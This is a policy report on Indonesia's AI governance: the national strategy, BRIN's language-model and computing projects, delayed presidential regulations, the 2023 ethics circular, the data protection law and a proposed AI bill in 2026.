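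On 20 June 2024, attackers used ransomware to lock a temporary national data centre in Surabaya, disrupting more than 200 public bodies, including immigration services at airports. They demanded $8 million. The government refused to pay, and the attackers later released a key for free, but officials admitted that most of the data had no backup. BPPT had good reason to want to combine the government's 2,700 data centres, since scattered records are hard to use and protect, but without backups, one attack on a shared centre can disrupt services across the country.

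### Who built the language resources

Indonesians speak more than 700 languages, and most of the best-known AI resources for them came from universities and companies. *IndoNLU* (Wilie et al., 2020) introduced twelve tests of how well a program understands Indonesian, along with a language model. *IndoNLG* (Cahyawijaya et al., 2021) added text generation in Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese. *NusaX* (Winata et al., 2022) provided sentences translated into ten local languages, including Acehnese, Balinese and Buginese. *NusaCrowd* (Cahyawijaya et al., 2022) gathered well over a hundred existing datasets.

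None of the three lead authors worked at BRIN. Their teams included researchers from the Bandung Institute of Technology, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and companies such as Gojek and Prosa.ai. Aji and Cohn, who wrote *LoraxBench* (2025), did not work at BRIN either. They tested models in 20 Indonesian languages on tasks such as reading comprehension, translation and cultural questions, and found that the models did worse in the smaller languages than in Indonesian.

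In November 2023, as part of an early plan for a national language model, BRIN announced a partnership with KORIKA, the companies GLAIR and Datasaur, and Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore. The plan thus drew on help from Singapore, whose strategy BPPT had admired.

Companies moved faster, and in November 2024 the mobile operator Indosat and the technology group GoTo launched Sahabat-AI, a family of open models for Indonesian and some local languages. The first versions had 8 and 9 billion parameters and were built on Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2. Although Sahabat-AI has a national purpose, much of its ability comes from the American companies' earlier training.

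### Foreign money and the argument over dependence

The largest investments also come from abroad. In April 2024, Microsoft promised to invest $1.7 billion in cloud computing and AI in Indonesia over four years, about 170 times the budget of the Korean project. The same month, the communications minister announced that Nvidia and Indosat planned a $200 million AI centre in Surakarta. Indosat is mostly foreign-owned, through a joint venture between Qatar's Ooredoo and Hong Kong's CK Hutchison.

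Indosat, Nvidia and the communications ministry opened another centre at Gadjah Mada University (UGM) on 13 August 2026. UGM (2026) calls it the country's first university-based AI technology centre. Majority state-owned Telkom has an agreement with the university to develop its own centre (UGM, *Universitas Gadjah Mada Partners with PT Telkom Indonesia (Persero) Tbk*).

Supporters of such deals can point to the state's limited means. Marsudi Wahyu Kisworo, a member of BRIN's steering council, said in 2024 that Indonesia had the talent but needed more incentives and better infrastructure from the government (Republika, *Indonesia Human Capital Capable to Develop AI Technology*, 2024). If the government will not pay for computers, researchers are better off using foreign ones than having none. Indonesian firms can also build on open models without repeating the most expensive part of the work.

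The argument against relying on foreign suppliers is that they have their own interests. KISTI expects the ASEAN project to help Korean makers of AI chips and security software expand abroad, and the 28 FuriosaAI chips in Cibinong are Korean. Engineers who learn on one company's chips are likely to buy more of them. A cloud provider can also raise its prices, and a foreign government can restrict exports. Hammam has presented Korika Chat as a matter of digital sovereignty for similar reasons.

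Dependence on foreign technology is much riskier for a public service that runs only on a foreign company's cloud than for Indonesian developers who have downloaded an open model, which they can keep running whatever its maker does next. It therefore makes sense for the government to accept the investment while keeping copies of its data and models on machines it controls. Banning foreign suppliers would mostly hurt Indonesian researchers, who have few domestic alternatives.

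### BRIN's priorities in 2026

Arif also argued for domestic capability on 6 August 2026, when BRIN's researchers met Prabowo at the palace. Liputan6's *BRIN Beberkan 6 Teknologi Prioritas, dari AI hingga Nuklir* (2026) lists the agency's six priority technologies as AI, semiconductors, genomics, quantum technology, nuclear technology and space. The AI proposals included chip-making, according to Tasyarani's *BRIN pitches advancing nuclear, AI in meeting with Prabowo* (2026). Prabowo also toured 15 booths of research products.

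Arif told the president that BRIN was building national capabilities and not simply "a multitude of products", as quoted in ANTARA's *BRIN prioritizes national technology capabilities* (2026). He correctly listed a top-500 computing centre among BRIN's facilities, although Korea had largely paid for it. His most concrete promise was in energy, where he estimated that a new gas storage method could save Rp26 trillion a year in fuel subsidies. ANTARA reports no comparable figure for AI.

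A few days later Arif argued that innovations should be judged on usefulness as well as sophistication, and that not every problem needs advanced technology, according to Republika's *Kepala BRIN Sebut tak Semua Harus Diselesaikan dengan Teknologi Canggih* (2026). ANTARA reported that he has also warned researchers against using AI to fabricate data and experiments to raise their publication numbers.

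In September Hammam, now an expert adviser to BRIN, applied the idea to AI. He said Indonesia should measure its progress in AI by the benefit to the public and not just by the number of scientific papers, Republika's *BRIN* (2026) reported. BRIN had absorbed his old agency five years earlier. His opinion was not formal policy, but it is close to Arif's position.

The standard is sensible, but BRIN would have to collect different figures to apply it. For 2024, BRIN reported 6,644 publications, 931 patent applications and 113 licensed patents across all fields. Its strategic plan lists 6,117 journal articles and 1,117 domestic patent applications for the same year, so even simple counts depend on what the agency includes. Only the number of licensed patents comes close to measuring use, and a company can license a patent without making anything from it.

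## From the strategy to ethics guidance and draft law

Much of Stranas KA depended on a presidential regulation that would oblige ministries to carry it out. President Prabowo appears not to have signed one by early December 2026, more than six years after BPPT had hoped to see it. Meanwhile, regulators have issued ethics guidance and parliament has passed a data protection law. The Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi, called Kominfo until 2024) has drafted two regulations, one on AI ethics and one containing an AI roadmap to 2029.

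### Six years of deadlines

In March 2020, Hammam Riza, then head of BPPT, announced the first target, July 2020 (Rizal, 2020). In July 2023, New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT) reported that a regulation was possible by the end of that year, after which officials would have about two more years to write the detailed rules.

Both dates passed. On 16 July 2025 Komdigi announced plans to draft a regulation, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting* (2026). It finished a draft of the roadmap in August. By October the draft was with the State Secretariat, which handles the president's paperwork, and the law ministry was checking it against other rules. The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, promised the regulation for early 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI rules pushed to 2026 as govt charts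 next move* (2025).

In June 2026 Meutya gave only the year 2026 as her new target. Her ministry had consulted companies in the United States, changed the draft and sent it to the State Secretariat, according to Antara News' *AI regulation aims to boost productive use of technology* (2026). On 27 July the ministry announced that drafting was complete. But on 19 October Meutya again said that a regulation and a roadmap were being prepared, according to Antara News' *Indonesia must determine its own AI development pace* (2026), and her deputy, Nezar Patria, said the same on 30 October. The July announcement probably meant only that the ministry had finished its own text.

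No official has fully explained the delay, but much of it has clear causes. BPPT and the research ministry, which were supposed to produce the regulation, no longer existed by September 2021. Generative AI then made the strategy look dated, and in late 2023 Kominfo asked KORIKA to revise it. The Jakarta Post reported that in 2025 officials were still debating which issues to prioritize and how each ministry should turn broad directions into its own rules.

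American companies may have added to the delay. Juwita (2026), in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*, reported that they were pressing the government while both drafts were at the State Secretariat. The roadmap draft had reached that office by October 2025, so the consultations and changes may have added several months, but they cannot explain the five years before that.

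### The guidance and laws in force

Kominfo's main guidance on AI is Circular Letter 9 of 2023, which the minister signed that December. It addresses businesses that program AI and the public and private operators of electronic systems, a broad category that includes government websites as well as online shops. It has nine values:

- inclusivity
- humanity
- security
- accessibility
- transparency
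- credibility and accountability
- protection of personal data
- sustainable development and the environment
- intellectual property

In the circular, the minister asks these organisations to write internal ethics policies and not to let AI make decisions on matters that concern humanity. The second request is so vague that its scope could be very wide or very narrow. A ministerial circular is guidance, not legislation, and this one has no penalties of its own, so a company that ignores it risks punishment only if it also breaks another law.

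The financial regulator, OJK, took a similar approach in November 2023, when it published a code of ethics for AI in financial technology with the industry's associations. The code asks firms to follow Pancasila and to make their AI beneficial, fair and accountable, transparent and explicable, and robust and secure. In April 2025 OJK added governance guidance for banks, which face larger risks. Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026) reports that Nezar warned in October 2026 that a mistake by an AI agent with authority to act for a bank could be "fatal" and might cause wider economic chaos.

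The Personal Data Protection Law is much stronger. BPPT had listed it as a quick win, and parliament passed it in September 2022, about two years after the strategy's launch. Article 10 lets people object to a decision based only on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal consequences or affects them significantly. For example, someone could object if their loan application was rejected automatically. Organisations must also assess the risks before they use data to make such decisions.

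Alia Yofira Karunian of ELSAM had wanted more than this in 2020: a right not to be subject to such decisions at all. A person who does not know that a program made a decision is unlikely to object to it. Article 15 also makes exceptions for purposes such as national security, law enforcement and the public interest in running the state. These exceptions matter for Stranas KA because many of the uses BPPT proposed were in government.

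The law's greatest weakness is that it still has no supervisory body to impose its administrative penalties, which include fines of up to 2 percent of annual revenue. The law's transition period ended in October 2024, but Rajah & Tann Asia's *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates* described the presidential regulation that would create the body as still a draft in 2026. Police can still pursue the crimes the law defines, such as unlawful disclosure of data, but a badly designed credit-scoring system is usually a matter for a regulator.

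The authorities use the Electronic Information and Transactions Law (the ITE Law) against deepfakes, because it makes it a crime to manipulate electronic information so that it seems authentic. In January 2025 police used it to charge a man arrested over fake videos in which Prabowo appeared to offer financial aid. The charge carries up to 12 years in prison. A year later Komdigi temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

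In 2024 UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, worked with Kominfo to assess Indonesia's readiness for AI. The assessment combines statistics with questions about law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. It is meant to help governments apply the ethics recommendation that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021. It covers more than BPPT's own review of strengths and weaknesses, but its recommendations do not bind the government.

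### What the two drafts would change

The roadmap began as a white paper. Komdigi consulted the public on it and on a concept for ethics guidelines in 2025. According to Fitrianggraeni and Putri, of an Indonesian law firm, 443 task force members from government, universities and industry were involved. Komdigi then turned the two texts into draft presidential regulations. In August 2026 Nezar spoke of a single regulation on both subjects, according to Kurniawan (2026), so the ministry may have decided to combine them.

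Meutya calls the result an umbrella. In Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026), she explained that Komdigi would set broad rules and the ministries and regulators responsible for each sector would write more detailed ones. This division makes sense because health officials, for example, know more about diagnostic software than Komdigi does. But the sector rules would still have to be drafted after the signing, and some sectors could wait years for them.

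The ethics draft has the more detailed duties. A version dated 27 January 2026 covers data providers and the developers, providers and operators of AI systems, according to Mondaq. It also covers ministries, other public bodies, parent companies and industry associations. The draft builds on the 2023 circular, as Makarim & Taira S.'s *Limiting the Unlimited* (2026) explains, and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to human rights, safety and the public interest. Systems with "unacceptable risk", meaning those that endanger users' safety and human rights, would be illegal. Other systems would face stricter oversight as their risk rises.

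Companies would also have to label AI-generated content. Kuniawan (2026) reports in *Indonesia's AI regulatory ambitions will face enforcement realities* that experts broadly welcomed the draft but warned that its definitions of risk were unclear, its requirements overlapped and it did not settle who would enforce them. BSA (2026), which represents software companies, objected to the draft's definition of AI and its provisions on risk categories, monitoring and incident reporting.

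BSA's members would benefit from lighter duties, but the complaint about definitions is fair. A hospital that buys a triage program can't work out its duties until it knows whether the program counts as high risk. BPPT's strategy had the same problem with definitions.

The roadmap draft deals mainly with coordination, money and early projects. Its Article 9 creates a National AI Coordination Task Force, led by the communications minister, to monitor the roadmap and prevent ministries from making conflicting rules. Danantara, the state investment agency, and the investment ministry would lead on finance. Investors would have to include plans for training local people in every strategic investment. The two drafts keep a good deal of Stranas KA:

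| Subject | Stranas KA (2020) | Drafts (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2020 to 2045 | 2026 to 2029 |
| Priorities | Five fields | Ten sectors, covering most of the original five fields |
| Coordination | KORI-KA for research, and several proposed councils | One task force under the communications minister |
| Money | State budget, at each ministry's request | A Sovereign AI Fund, public-private partnerships and other mixed financing |
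| Early projects | Eleven quick wins, including a COVID-19 chatbot | Fast-track projects such as food price prediction, tuberculosis screening and hoax detection |
| Human oversight | Three forms, with no rule on which to use | A requirement, with further duties for higher-risk systems |

The single task force improves on the many councils BPPT proposed. Its chair would sit in the cabinet, unlike KORIKA's chairman. But Komdigi also promotes AI, so its minister would be both encouraging companies to invest and checking how well the plan protects the public. Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, the ministry's director general for digital ecosystems, has called the regulation "an enabler" and not a matter of compliance. He cited a study in which about 80 percent of Indonesians had used AI, but its contribution to productivity was only around 13 percent. It is unclear what the second figure measures, but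 his main concern was evidently that Indonesians were getting too little out of AI.

The new sectors include finance, energy and the environment, housing, security and the creative economy. BPPT's "education and research" appears in Meutya's list as "education". This may be only a shorter label, but it fits the plan's smaller role for research agencies.

Fitrianggraeni and Putri write that the roadmap would replace fragmented rules based on general laws such as the ITE Law and the data protection law. The roadmap could add to those laws and coordinate how ministries apply them, but it could not replace them. It also would not fully meet BPPT's promise, because it would give legal force to a plan covering about four years, while Stranas KA runs for 25.

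### BRIN's part and the ethics commission

BRIN came closest to writing AI rules in 2022 and 2023. According to MFAT, BRIN set up its centre for AI and cyber security in 2022 partly to draft them, and KORIKA was on the team preparing the presidential regulation. BRIN's own rule gives the centre only an advisory role, so it was probably preparing material for others to turn into law. The work did not produce a regulation.

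Komdigi has been in charge since 2025. BRIN staff may well have been among the 443 people in Komdigi's task force, but Fitrianggraeni and Putri do not name BRIN among the institutions that would lead the roadmap's financing or fast-track projects. BRIN also had no leading role in the older rules. Kominfo issued the circular and took the data protection bill through parliament, while OJK worked with the financial technology associations.

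KORIKA has kept more influence on policy than BRIN. VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations* (2025) credits KORIKA with an important part in drafting the regulations. At a KORIKA summit in September 2025, Hammam argued against rushing into sanctions.

The ethics commission that BPPT wanted as the main authority on AI does not appear to exist. BRIN's committees give ethical clearance to research, so they could review a trial of diagnostic software on patients, but a bank does not need their approval to install a finished lending system. In February 2026, experts complained that nobody had settled who would enforce the new ethics rules, which suggests that this gap remains.

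### Indonesia's positions abroad

Indonesia has signed international statements on AI more readily than it has passed rules at home. It backed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in 2024 and the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in 2025. As a member of ASEAN, it also supports the association's voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics, published in 2024. Batam News Asia's *Indonesia prepares AI presidential regulation to balance innovation and accountability* (2026) reported that Komdigi's secretary general attended a Tokyo forum of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in March 2026. The group supports principles that the G7 countries developed. It is less clear whether Indonesia has joined the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. At the UN, Indonesia belongs to the Non-Aligned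 Movement, which wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Indonesia takes a more cautious position on advanced AI in general. In Antara News' *Indonesia urges 'safety by design' in global AI development* (2026), Meutya asked developers to take enough time to build in safeguards, but she did not call for a general slowdown.

### Parliament and the argument over a law

On 17 November 2026 parliament's Commission I, which deals with communications and defence, proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme. Its deputy chair, Dave Laksono, called the need urgent and said that Indonesia was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore (Putra, 2026, *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*). Bob Hasan, who chairs the legislative committee, was willing to give the bill an early place if it had an academic draft, the study that explains why a bill is necessary and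 what it should contain. Without one, the bill would go on the medium-term list.

Commission I left the decision on urgency to Bob's committee because it was still working on other bills, including the cybersecurity bill that BPPT had asked for in 2020. An early place for the AI bill may therefore not mean an early law. But the government has not waited for parliament on every digital threat. In the same month, it was preparing rules against attacks by AI agents and working with the National Cyber and Crypto Agency, according to CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026).

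The Jakarta Post editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) argues that executive orders and decrees are not enough for such a consequential technology. Indonesian law supports part of this argument. Only national laws and local regulations can create criminal penalties, so the president could prohibit a dangerous AI system by regulation but could not make its use a crime punishable by prison. A president can also replace a presidential regulation without parliament's agreement, as Widodo did with the one on BRIN after about four months, but changing a law requires that agreement.

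Dave's comparison with the neighbours is weaker. Singapore has relied largely on voluntary frameworks for AI, and the United States, which he also called further ahead, has no comprehensive federal AI law. Vietnam would be a better example because its parliament passed an AI law in December 2025.

Meutya cited the example of World App, which the government blocked in 2025 after it had collected biometric data from large numbers of Indonesians, many of whom were paid to have their eyes scanned. The government did not need an AI law to block the app, but it acted only after people had handed over data that they cannot change. Clear rules on biometric collection might have prevented the scans.

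Those who prefer to wait think early rules could be the wrong ones. Hammam wants the government to make full use of existing laws before it adds penalties that might discourage innovation. Nezar wants to map the technology first so that rules do not become too burdensome. In Antara News' *Indonesia stresses tailored approach for digital economy regulations* (2026), Edwin warned against copying other countries' rules for the digital economy and said the state should step in when a market fails. He was not speaking about AI in particular. His test also allows more intervention than it seems to, since economists count harm to third parties as a market failure.

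Not all business groups are asking for delay. Torres, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, calls the roadmap timely and wants one predictable framework to replace reliance on general digital laws, provided its duties are proportionate to risk. While the draft remains unsigned, companies can't rely on its rules or assume that they will be free of them.

Hammam is right that Indonesia has not yet made full use of its existing laws, but the government is mostly responsible for that. Parliament asked for a data protection authority in 2022, and Prabowo can create it without another vote. The authority should come first, because it would give people somewhere to take complaints about automated decisions. A law limited to the most dangerous uses could follow once officials had real cases to learn from, but it would need a clearer definition of high risk than Komdigi's draft had in February.
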